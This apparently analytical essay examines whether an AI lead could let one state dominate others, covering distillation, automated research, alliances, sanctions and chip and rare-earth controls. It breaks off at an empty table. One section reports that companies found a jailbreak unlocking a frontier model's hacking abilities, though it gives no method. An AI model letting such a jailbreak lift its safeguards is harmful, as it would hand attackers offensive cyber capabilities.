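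On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale." Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation in July talks as a standard technique. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), an unnamed American official said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

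Neither side is neutral, since the official has a policy to defend and the developers want credit for their own work. If distillation is the main reason, the gap should widen as American companies get better at blocking it. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out the month after the accusations and did well, but Moonshot had probably collected most of its training data by then, so the model's success is only weak evidence against the distillation explanation.

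Distillation depends on the leader selling access to its best models. A government that wanted to dominate others could tell its companies to stop, but they would lose the revenue that pays for the next model. Followers could then copy nothing newer than the last model on sale. If China led and its companies kept publishing their models, American developers could download the weights instead of relying on distillation.

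Theft would get around such a ban. A spy who copies the weights gets the whole model, and even a large model fits on a few disks. Constantin reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the cryptographic research and use it to break encryption. Constantin also cites the Financial Times for the view that Anthropic and OpenAI remain vulnerable to state hackers. The thief would still need chips to run the model, and American export controls make these harder for China to get.

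Followers can also discover the same things independently. Anthropic and OpenAI did so in cryptography, and OpenAI took weeks to match Mythos at hacking. Both are American companies with plenty of chips and similar staff, so Chinese laboratories would presumably take longer. But those laboratories now have a useful clue, because they know that a weakness exists and have the NSA's advice on what to replace.

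### Can a short lead become decisive?

So far, a lead of a few months has let one government learn a secret early but has not left its rivals helpless. Automated research might change this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe, and dispute, a version of the dominance argument in which a decisive strategic advantage is close once AI can substantially speed up AI research.

Suppose the leader is six months ahead when it automates its research, and that this makes its progress ten times as fast. Six months later, it has made five years of ordinary progress, while its rival, still moving at the ordinary pace, has only reached the level the leader had when it automated. How the gap changes after that depends on the rival. The table gives the gap in months of ordinary progress.

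| Illustrative case | Gap after 6 months | Gap after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| The rival never speeds up | 60 | 114 |
| The rival also becomes ten times as fast after 6 months | 60 | 60 |
| The rival becomes only three times as fast after 6 months | 60 | 102 |
| The rival steals the leader's model after 3 months and becomes three times as fast | 21 | 63 |
| Automation makes each side only twice as fast, the rival after 6 months | 12 | 12 |

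When both sides reach the same research speed, the rival is still six months behind, as it was at the start, but the leader's systems are ahead by what would once have been five years of progress. That lead could be enough for a disarming cyberattack even if it stops growing. A rival with fewer chips falls further behind. Stealing the leader's model closes the gap for a while and speeds up the rival's own research, which makes theft much more valuable than it is today.

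### Chips, factories and experiments

The argument depends heavily on the factor of ten. AI researchers spend much of their effort on experiments, and an experiment that needs 10,000 chips for a week still needs them when an AI has designed it. If half the time goes to waiting for experiments and AI does the rest of the work ten times as fast, overall progress would be only about 1.8 times as fast (1/(0.5 + 0.05)). In six months the leader would make about 11 months of ordinary progress, rather than the 60 months that a full tenfold speedup would give. If only a tenth of the time went to experiments, the leader would make about 32 months of progress.

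These shares are not fixed, because AI might choose better experiments or learn more from small ones. But a shortage of computing power would probably hurt the follower more. With a data center one-fourteenth the size of the leader's, it could run far fewer large experiments, no matter how clever its automated researchers were.

Manufacturing speed also limits what a state can gain from an AI lead. Five years of progress in AI does not give it five years' output of interceptors, submarines or power stations. A short lead is most dangerous in cyberattacks and codebreaking, which do not have to wait for factories.

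Evidence from late 2026 suggests that research is speeding up, but not that anyone is close to a tenfold speedup. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027 unless governments or companies deliberately slowed down. Its main evidence was an estimate that AI was already accelerating one company's research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, from the same month, Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings.

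Both results could be right, because AI does very well where a computer can check the answer quickly, as with a proof, an exploit or a piece of code, and less well at deciding what is worth studying. If that pattern holds, automated research would advance unevenly and reach security and mathematics early. Others expect the full effect much later. In a November debate that Dwarkesh Patel hosted, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

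### Months or years?

Most of these countermeasures work against a lead of a few months if AI progresses at roughly today's pace. Defenders can find most flaws with slightly older models, armies can learn to jam or block new weapons, and competitors can copy or rediscover what the leader has done. Replacing cryptography is the exception, because it takes longer than the lead lasts.

Most of these measures fail against a lead of years, or against a lead of a few calendar months in which the leader makes years of progress. The leader's models could find flaws that the defender's would miss. New weapons would arrive before anyone had countered the old ones, and the leader could stop selling the models that others learn from. Theft might still help a state with enough chips, which probably means China or the United States and few others.

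The countermeasures most likely to keep working are those that don't require the defender to be as clever as the attacker, such as isolated networks, one-time pads and pumps that people can work by hand. A state could use them to protect its military command and water supply, but not to run a modern banking system.

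## Can alliances restrain the leading state?

A country that can't keep up with the leading state alone might do better in an alliance. It could join a coalition against the leader, which works only if the members together are strong enough to resist. If it is already the leader's ally, it could try to restrain the leader from within the alliance. To do that, it only needs to have something the leader wants.

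### Do states combine against the strongest?

According to balance-of-power theory, alliances do restrain the leading state. In the theory's best-known form, no state comes to dominate a system of several great powers, because the others notice the threat and respond in time by forming alliances, building up their own forces and copying whatever made the strongest state strong. Kenneth Waltz, the theory's most influential modern advocate, wrote that in international politics "success leads to failure" (quoted in Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit*, 1994). Waltz thought this was true of every century we know about.

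Most of the evidence comes from modern Europe, where coalitions defeated Louis XIV, Napoleon and, twice, Germany. In *The Balance of Power in World History*, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) and other scholars tested the theory with eight case studies of older or non-European systems, which it was not built to explain. The cases include the Middle East during the rise of Assyria, the Greek cities facing Persia, the Mediterranean during the rise of Rome, and ancient India and China.

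They counted a state as balancing only if it acted to check the power that might dominate the whole system. A king who allied with Assyria against a hated neighbor therefore counted as bandwagoning (siding with the stronger party), even if he thought he was defending himself. They classed a system as hierarchical once one state dominated most of it, since even Rome never ruled all the peoples it dealt with. They also looked for failed attempts at balancing, so that the theory could be found right about how states behave even where it was wrong about the result.

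In many historical cases, one state came to dominate. Qin used bribes and separate deals to break up the alliances against it, and it united China in 221 BCE after conquering its last six rivals. The Greek cities that fought Persia in 480 BCE won, but many other Greeks had sided with Persia.

Kaufman and colleagues point out that a state dominates more easily when it can use each gain to make the next. Assyria and Rome did this with conquered land and soldiers. Ancient conquerors are an imperfect guide to a world with nuclear weapons, but this condition might well recur. AI that helps to build better AI could have the same effect without any conquest.

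In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, Nexon reviewed four books on balance-of-power theory and thought that only a "weak" version of it might be worth saving. He explains in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* that this version no longer ties the mechanisms Waltz described to the outcomes Waltz predicted, so one state may still end up on top even if states feel pressure to balance.

After the Cold War, the United States was stronger than any state had ever been, yet no coalition formed against it. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson 2010) examines five centuries of great-power alliances and separates contests on the European continent from responses to the world's leading sea power, which are closer to the American case. States often combined against the strongest power on the continent but seldom against the leading sea power. When power became more concentrated, coalitions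 against the leading sea power became fewer and smaller. Great powers allied with it more often than against it.

Levy and Thompson attribute the difference to what each kind of power threatens. A large army can invade a country and replace its government, while a navy mostly protects trade. Other great powers may resent the terms of that trade without fearing for their independence, and some also want the sea power's help against a dangerous neighbor.

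A leading state that mostly sold AI services would closely resemble a sea power, and other states would probably tolerate it. But if its neighbors thought it could disable their armed forces, they would have as much reason for fear as Napoleon's neighbors had. The same data centers can support both commercial services and such attacks, so a lead might look commercial until quite late. China would probably provoke a coalition sooner than the United States would, because it has 14 land neighbors and territorial disputes with several countries.

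### Why states wait

Even governments that recognize a threat have reasons to let others deal with it. Suppose ten states could each spend 4 units on a common defense, and each contribution gives every one of the ten 1 unit of benefit. If all of them contribute, each comes out 6 units ahead. But each state gains only 1 unit from the 4 it spends, so it would rather let the others pay.

How states respond to a threat from the leading state depends on their location and strength. Its neighbors tend to help oppose it, since they would be attacked first. Very weak states tend to join the stronger side because their resistance would change nothing. States in the middle often hedge, cooperating with the leading state while encouraging others to take on the burden of opposing it. Others join the leading state for a share of the spoils, as Italy joined Germany in June 1940, when France was nearly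 beaten.

The leading state can encourage all of this, for example by offering cheap chips or early access to its best models to the first country that leaves a coalition, and threatening to give the last one nothing. This lowers q in the simple test.

States can also balance against the wrong country. Kaufman and colleagues note that a system may contain several states that could come to dominate it, and that trying to stop one may help another. When Japan and the Netherlands restricted sales of chipmaking machines to China in 2023, they were helping to contain a country they feared and also helping the United States stay ahead.

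### Iraq and soft balancing

States that can't or won't oppose a leading state militarily might still make its plans slower and more expensive. The political scientist Robert Pape argued in 2005 that this was happening to the United States, mainly over Iraq. France, Germany and Russia used the Security Council to deny the invasion a legal mandate, and Turkey refused to let American troops invade through its territory. Pape thought these governments had begun to worry about American power combined with a new willingness to start preventive wars. He expected that they might move on to military balancing if the United States continued this policy.

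Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth replied the same year that ordinary politics explained these events better. Gerhard Schröder, the German chancellor, was behind in the polls before the September 2002 election, and opposing the war helped him win. German soldiers then guarded American bases in Germany while American troops fought in Iraq, which suggests that Germany was not trying to resist American power in general. Two other critics, Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander, thought that so-called soft balancing was just the usual friction between governments.

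Brooks and Wohlforth explain motives better, at least for Germany, but motives matter less for restraint than costs do. Other countries paid about $54 billion of the $61 billion cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which had a UN mandate. In the 2003 war, the United States had far fewer partners and paid for most of the war and its aftermath itself. The opposition raised C in the simple test, perhaps by a lot, but the Bush administration went ahead anyway, either because it underestimated C or because it was willing to accept it.

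### How fast could a leader outgrow a coalition?

The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so all other countries together produce about three times as much. If AI made the American economy grow much faster than the rest, that ratio would shrink. If the ratio starts at R and annual growth is g in the leading state and h elsewhere, the leading state's output equals that of all other countries combined after ln R / ln((1 + g)/(1 + h)) years. For R = 3, g = 30 percent and h = 3 percent, that is about 4.7 years.

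| Leader's starting share | Its growth per year | Growth elsewhere | Years to equal the rest | Years to reach 90% of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30% | 3% | 4.7 | 14 |
| 25% | 10% | 3% | 17 | 50 |
| 25% | 30% | 15% | 9.0 | 27 |
| 17% (roughly China's) | 30% | 3% | 6.8 | 16 |

Growth of 30 percent would be extraordinary, since China's best year this century, 2007, was about 14 percent. At 10 percent, a coalition would have most of two decades to organize. The third row shows how much it helps the other countries to share in the growth, for example by copying the leader's technology. But the table counts every other country as a member of the coalition. If countries producing a third of the remaining output stayed out, a leader growing at 30 percent would match the coalition's output in three years.

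Growth might also speed up as an economy gets bigger. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers an economy in which AI does the work, so more output buys more AI and robots, which produce more output. His simplified equation, Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting size and k a constant, makes the growth rate proportional to size. If one economy starts at 25 units with 5 percent annual growth and another starts at 17 units with 3.4 percent, the first is about 1.5 times as big as the second at the beginning, 2.9 times after 15 years and more than ten times after 19. A state could in principle come to dominate this way without attacking anyone or breaking a rule. Davidson calls his conclusions tentative and says most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth very much.

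Davidson himself raises several objections, the first of which is about trade. Countries that trade freely grow as a unit, so if the rest of the world has 75 percent of output and the same technology, it would outgrow the United States. To prevent this, the United States would first have to exceed 50 percent of world output. He thinks it might, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 percent.

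No country makes everything it needs, so a leading state that cut off trade would have to rebuild whole industries. Davidson imagines its output falling to a third of its previous level for a while. He thinks a government might accept this if growth were so fast that the economy recovered within months or weeks. The state could also reduce trade gradually, or threaten to cut it off to get better terms.

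*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* treats the spread of technology as the most serious objection to the idea that one could. The leader's AI would be most useful in combination with workers, factories and materials, and most of those are abroad. American systems might tell German workers how to build better robots in German factories, and Germany would then have them. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales. A reader who commented on the article on the forum LessWrong disputes this objection, arguing that if AI systems did all the sensitive research, there would be no human experts to recruit or bribe, so leaks would become rare. The commenter thinks even a small country with a big enough head start could outgrow everyone, provided nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

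That may be true of research secrets, but it doesn't cover the robots in Germany. A buyer can take a machine apart even if few people understood its design.

Davidson thinks that outgrowing the rest of the world alone would take more coordination than the United States has. He finds it more likely that the United States and its allies, which already produce more than half of world output, would jointly shut out authoritarian states. The allies would then add to the leader's strength, but they would also be taking a risk, which Davidson illustrates with 100 people of equal wealth. If 51 of them combine to leave the other 49 behind, nothing stops 26 of the 51 from doing the same to the other 25. A shared ideology or a promise that the members could not break might prevent this. Without one of these, an ally that helps the leader past the halfway mark becomes easier for the leader to discard.

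Greater economic output also does not guarantee the power to coerce. A coalition whose nuclear weapons could survive an attack would not have to match the leader's economy to protect its territory.

### What could an ally refuse?

Attlee hurried to Washington in December 1950 after Truman said there had always been "active consideration" of using the atomic bomb in Korea, where Chinese troops were driving American forces back. About a hundred British Labour MPs signed a letter of protest. Attlee feared a wider war in which the Soviet Union would attack Western Europe, and Britain was an obvious target because American bombers used its airfields.

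Attlee wanted a promise that the United States would not use the bomb without consulting Britain. Truman gave him one in conversation, but his own advisers talked him out of putting it in writing. In the final statement, Truman said only that he hoped never to use the bomb and wished to keep Attlee "at all times informed" of developments that might change the situation. The following April, Truman transferred nine atomic bombs to the air force for possible use in the Far East.

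Truman never used nuclear weapons in Korea, but Attlee deserves only some of the credit. Good targets were scarce, the stockpile was still small, and the military wanted to save it for a war with the Soviet Union. Britain gained firmer influence from its airfields, which American bombers needed to reach many Soviet targets. In January 1952 the two governments announced that using the bases in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision." The agreement did not cover bombers flying from anywhere else. During the 1960s, longer-range aircraft and intercontinental missiles made the British airfields much less important, which removed most of the practical basis for Britain's say over American nuclear plans.

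Turkey went further in 2003, when it refused to let the United States send about 62,000 soldiers through its territory to open a northern front in Iraq. The United States had offered billions of dollars in aid, but polls showed that a huge majority of Turks opposed the war. On March 1 the Turkish parliament voted 264 to 250 to allow the deployment, with 19 abstentions. The motion failed because the constitution required a majority of those present, and it fell three votes short.

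Turkey's refusal to let American troops invade Iraq from its territory in 2003 changed the plan of the war but delayed it by a few weeks at most. The equipment of an American division, waiting on ships off the Turkish coast, went through the Suez Canal to Kuwait, and about a thousand paratroopers dropped into northern Iraq instead. Baghdad fell on April 9. Some American officers later blamed the missing northern front for letting Iraqi fighters escape and join the insurgency.

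In both cases the ally's influence came from something the United States needed, and lasted about as long as the need did. AI would probably reduce several such needs. Long-range drones could make some foreign bases unnecessary, machines could replace allied soldiers, and better analysis of satellite images could replace some shared intelligence. The leading state could also plan around a refusal faster than the Pentagon did in 2003. Other needs are harder to remove. Some depend on geography, such as access to mineral deposits or to the sea passages between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The leading state may also need foreign customers to pay for its data centers, and parts that only allied companies make.

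### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The United States tested its allies' patience in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic had released the models Claude Fable 5, which anyone could use, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is mostly for vetted organizations. Shortly before, the company had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries.

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the export control order (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality right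 away, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Earlier US controls had mainly covered chips and other hardware (Martin, *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*, 2026).

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found one that unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic said the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find.

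Allied governments were in the same position as China. Fortune (2026) reported on June 14 that Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said nobody had done anything wrong but countries would be at fault if they failed to "build out and diversify." Two days later, Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six members of the G7 were "quite annoyed and upset."

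The G7 leaders, meeting that week in Evian, France, began to discuss an exemption for "trusted partners" over dinner on Monday, mainly with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) cites three diplomats on the plan, and The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* reports that the partners might be countries or companies. President Macron argued that Europe needed Mythos to protect its power, water and hospital networks, according to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* (2026). Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that he also raised the issue with the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI on Wednesday.

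On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls altogether on June 30, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that users everywhere would have Fable 5 back the next day.

In the same weeks, the administration barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public, according to Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy's (2026) Carnegie Endowment article, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*. Elsewhere in the article, they say more cautiously that it "appeared to strong-arm" the company into limiting access. The administration later dropped those limits too.

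### Did the allies change Washington's mind?

The allies complained at the highest level, including to the commerce secretary, and the controls ended two weeks later. The timing suggests that the complaints may have contributed. The White House said at the time that it had an open line of communication with its allies.

Most of the other evidence points to domestic reasons. The first users to get a model back were all American, whereas a decision driven by allies' complaints would probably have included at least a few trusted foreign partners. Anthropic also gave the government a good deal in return. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that it agreed to let federal authorities test new models before release and to work with other companies on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on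 Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* also links the decision to the company's security commitments. In the full quotation given in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick said that the work with Anthropic would "strengthen America's leadership in AI" and did not mention allies.

Michael Aaron Cody offers another explanation in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026). He argues that the ban harmed Anthropic's customers a lot and protected nobody, because the order left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on sale and that model had roughly similar hacking abilities. This is a good argument against the order as written, but GPT-5.5 was also American, so Washington could have restricted both models. A longer ban would have faced foreign competition by October, when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out.

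Allied pressure may have made officials slightly more eager to settle, but there is no sign that it was decisive. The allies' reported responses were requests, complaints and plans to depend less on American companies. None included a threat to withhold something the United States needed.

The next order could also be easier to sustain. This one hurt American businesses because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign ones. A company that verified its customers' nationality in advance could cut off foreigners and keep serving Americans, and the allies would then object without millions of American users joining them.

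### Middle powers and the two AI blocs

Carney's advice to diversify is hard to carry out. According to the May 2025 figures, countries other than the United States and China together had about a tenth of the world's GPU cluster performance. Pooling all of it would give them less than a seventh of the American total. They have not done so, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues find governments pursuing very different plans. Some want their own national models, and some want to build a frontier model together. Others are concentrating on adopting AI quickly or on finding a chokepoint they can control, and many have made no serious move.

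Which plan makes sense depends, they argue, on how fast the best models improve and on how far ahead they are of open-source and other cheap alternatives. This gives four possible worlds:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Slower progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

If American models are only slightly better than the alternatives, a country that loses access to them can switch, so Washington gains little by cutting it off. Chokepoint World is the scenario that could lead to a decisive advantage. In this scenario, a few companies have systems that nobody can copy, more computing power brings large improvements, and laboratories have learned to prevent distillation. The United States would then have the means and the motive to ration its best models. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the best protection for some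 middle powers would be a position in the supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to exclude them.

They recommend looking for such positions now, because these would be useful in almost any of the four worlds. That is sensible advice for a country like the Netherlands, which already has one, but it doesn't much help the many governments with nothing comparable to withhold.

Both leading states are recruiting partners. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group meant to strengthen AI supply chains, with China as its unstated target. China has launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose 29 founding members include Russia and Pakistan. Neither group resembles a military alliance, and the Chinese organization deals mainly with AI standards and rules. Joining the Chinese organization would hardly count as balancing by the strict definition that Kaufman and colleagues used.

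Kazakhstan joined both the US and Chinese AI blocs within three weeks. It has minerals and cheap electricity, a deal worth up to $10 billion involving the American chipmaker Nvidia, and record Chinese investment. ABC News' *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026) quotes Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat: "everyone is hedging." The State Department has warned that members of Pax Silica can't be trusted partners while taking a substantial part in rival efforts, which may make hedging harder.

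Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the competition gives power to "swing countries" such as Kazakhstan and Indonesia. For now it probably does, since each side has something to offer and wants to keep the other from gaining members. But the swing countries' bargaining power depends on having two suppliers worth choosing between. If one side's models pulled years ahead, Kazakhstan could still sell its minerals, but it could no longer get a better price by threatening to go to the other side.

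## Can sanctions and supply controls restrain the leading state?

A leading state has to buy minerals and many other things from abroad, and the sellers could cut it off for two reasons. They might want it to change its conduct, so they would hurt its economy and offer to resume sales once it complied. Or they might only want to keep it from growing stronger. That wouldn't depend on its government giving in, because a laboratory that can't get more chips can't train a much larger model.

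*Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape, 1997) distinguishes economic sanctions, which press a government to change its political behavior, from strategic embargoes, which withhold particular goods to prevent or delay improvements in a rival's military. Pape measures the pressure from sanctions by how much national income the target loses. A policy can fail as a sanction and still succeed as an embargo. Changing Beijing's policies was never the main purpose of American chip controls, and they have not visibly done so.

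### How often do sanctions change a state's conduct?

The best-known attempt to count how often sanctions succeed is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), first published in 1985. It scores each case from one to four on how far the target did what the senders wanted, and from one to four on how much the sanctions contributed. It counts a case as a success if the two scores multiply to nine or more. By this standard, 40 of the 115 cases from 1914 to 1990 succeeded, or about a third. The 2007 edition covers 174 cases and has a similar overall rate. Sanctions that sought a modest change succeeded about half the time, but those meant to stop a military adventure succeeded only about a fifth of the time.

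Pape reexamined the 40 successes and accepted five. Of the rest, he judged that force had settled 18, the targets in eight had never made the concessions, six were not economic sanctions by his definition, and three were unclear. Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of the original researchers, defended the study, and Pape answered in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Much of the dispute is about whether sanctions deserve any credit when the military was also involved. Hufbauer himself later wrote in a Cato Unbound essay that success is "in the eye of the beholder."

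Both counts concentrate on sanctions that governments actually imposed. A target that expects to be badly hurt may give in as soon as it hears the threat, which leaves the stubborn targets to be counted. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005*, therefore included threats. They found 1,412 cases and measured success in three ways:

| What counts as success | All 1,412 cases | The 1,024 cases with a known outcome |
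|---|---|---|
| The target gave in, partly or fully | 27.2% | 37.5% |
| The target gave in or negotiated a settlement | 40.8% | 56% |
| The sender got more of what it wanted than the target did | 32.2% | 44% |

Much of the gap between Pape's 4 percent (five of 115) and the 56 percent in the table comes from what each study counts. Of the 576 successes by the broadest measure, 262 came before anyone had imposed sanctions. Morgan and colleagues count a changed rule on imported beef the same as an abandoned weapons program, and nearly half of their cases are pure trade disputes, which Pape leaves out.

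Sanctions imposed by several states together succeeded 51 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for those imposed by a single state. Later work on the same data found that success was most consistently associated with severe costs to the target and the involvement of an international institution. Both would be hard to arrange against a leading state, because it would have a very large economy and could block the Security Council. The United States has been the most frequent target of sanctions and threats, with 103 cases, though many of these were presumably trade disputes. A coalition that wanted the leading state to give up an AI advantage would be asking for something far more valuable than a trade concession. The one-in-five success rate for sanctions meant to stop military adventures seems to me a better guide than any figure in the table, and even that may be too high.

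### Russia since 2022

Russia is the largest recent test of sanctions on a major power. The United States threatened sanctions for months, but Russia invaded Ukraine anyway. Western governments then froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, cut large banks off from the SWIFT payment network and stopped selling Russia advanced electronics.

In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund expected the Russian economy to shrink by 8.5 percent that year. It shrank by less than 2 percent and grew in each of the next two years, partly because the government spent heavily on the war. China and India bought oil that Europe had stopped buying. Traders in countries such as Turkey and the United Arab Emirates resold Western chips, and Ukrainian investigators kept finding them in Russian missiles.

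Russia still paid more for parts, sold its oil at a discount and lost the use of its reserves. This may have weakened its army, so the measures had some value as an embargo. But they did not make Russia withdraw, even at the start, when its government had had the least time to adjust.

The American and Chinese economies are each many times larger than Russia's, so cutting off either would cost the countries imposing sanctions much more than cutting off Russia has. The United States also issues the currency in which much of the world trades and saves, so other governments could hardly sanction the Federal Reserve as they did the Russian central bank.

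### Who controls what AI needs?

An embargo works best at a chokepoint, and the AI supply chain has several.

| Input | Who controls it | Who would suffer from a cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits | Netherlands (ASML), using American and German parts | Chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States; China already can't buy the best ones |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | Taiwan (TSMC), with South Korea and the United States well behind | The United States above all |
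| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea (SK Hynix and Samsung) and the United States (Micron) | Both leading states |
| Light-sensitive chemicals and coating machines for chipmaking | Japan | Every advanced chipmaker |
| Chip designs and design software | United States | China, and American allies that make chips |
| Rare earths and gallium | China | The United States, Europe and Japan |

Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that factories need to make the best chips efficiently. High-bandwidth memory uses chips stacked beside the processor so that the processor doesn't have to wait for data. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that this memory is in short supply even without an embargo.

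Electricity is a bottleneck for AI, but neither leading state has to import much of it, so other countries can't restrain either one by cutting off its supply. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Tian and Wen, 2026) describes how China's rapid construction of power plants could help it narrow the AI gap. Cheap power partly makes up for less efficient chips, but not for having too few of them.

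Most of these chokepoints belong to the United States or its allies. A coalition against China could use nearly all of them, while one against the United States would have to include either China or countries that rely on American protection.

### American chip controls on China

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licenses to sell China the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Nvidia designed weaker chips that fell just below the limits, and Washington tightened the limits a year later. It extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024.

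Then the policy became less consistent. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent of the proceeds. In January 2026 officials began considering applications case by case. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

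The controls have done most damage to China's production of chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each is less powerful. A longer analysis by Epoch AI finds that memory is the tightest limit for now. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, a lead that will shrink to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly three times to nine times between those years, because Huawei has to use older manufacturing processes. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Multiplying Nvidia's lead in memory by its lead in computing power per gigabyte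 gives a much wider gap than 25-fold, so the exact size is uncertain. Huawei hopes to compensate by stacking circuits on top of one another, but its first AI chip built that way isn't due until 2030.

China has also obtained chips that the rules were meant to block. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. But on December 3, 2026, he told a Senate committee that he believed smuggling was going on, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

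*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, over five times the power capacity of Huawei's Horinger site. Part of the evidence comes from customs records, in which China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. Taiwan records where a shipment goes first, while China records where the goods were made, so a server that travels through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in the Chinese figures. The mismatch alone is evidence of indirect trade, not smuggling, because the category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. The prices are stronger evidence, because servers passing through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines. Nanos and colleagues work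 for a firm that sells this kind of data, so they gain from the attention, but Huang's testimony makes their main claim hard to dismiss.

Chinese companies don't need to import chips if they can rent them abroad. An American rule in force since November 19, 2026 is meant to close this way around the existing limits on shipments, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control office. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that sellers need a license if they know that chips will go to a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100 chips, while China was renting the equivalent of about a million. Data centers already above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia,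 Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies there.

Enforcement will depend on cloud companies knowing who their customers are. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs a formal system of customer checks even to enforce the rules it already had. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can still build a data center in the United States and use it from China.

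Chinese developers are learning to work with domestic chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that these chips are running popular models and starting to train new ones. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* says this claim still needs a technical check.

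The controls have kept China far behind in computing power, but not equally far behind in AI models, where the average gap is seven months. Distillation, smuggling, rented chips and more efficient training methods all help to explain the difference. Without the controls, China might have caught up. It might also have kept buying from Nvidia and put less money into Huawei, so a policy that slows China this decade could make it harder to embargo in the next.

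### China's rare-earth controls

Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which go into the strong magnets in cars, wind turbines and missiles. China mines most of the world's supply and refines more than 90 percent of it, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025, two days after Trump announced steep tariffs on most countries, China started requiring licenses to export seven of the metals. Carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks, and Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week in May.

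| Date | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
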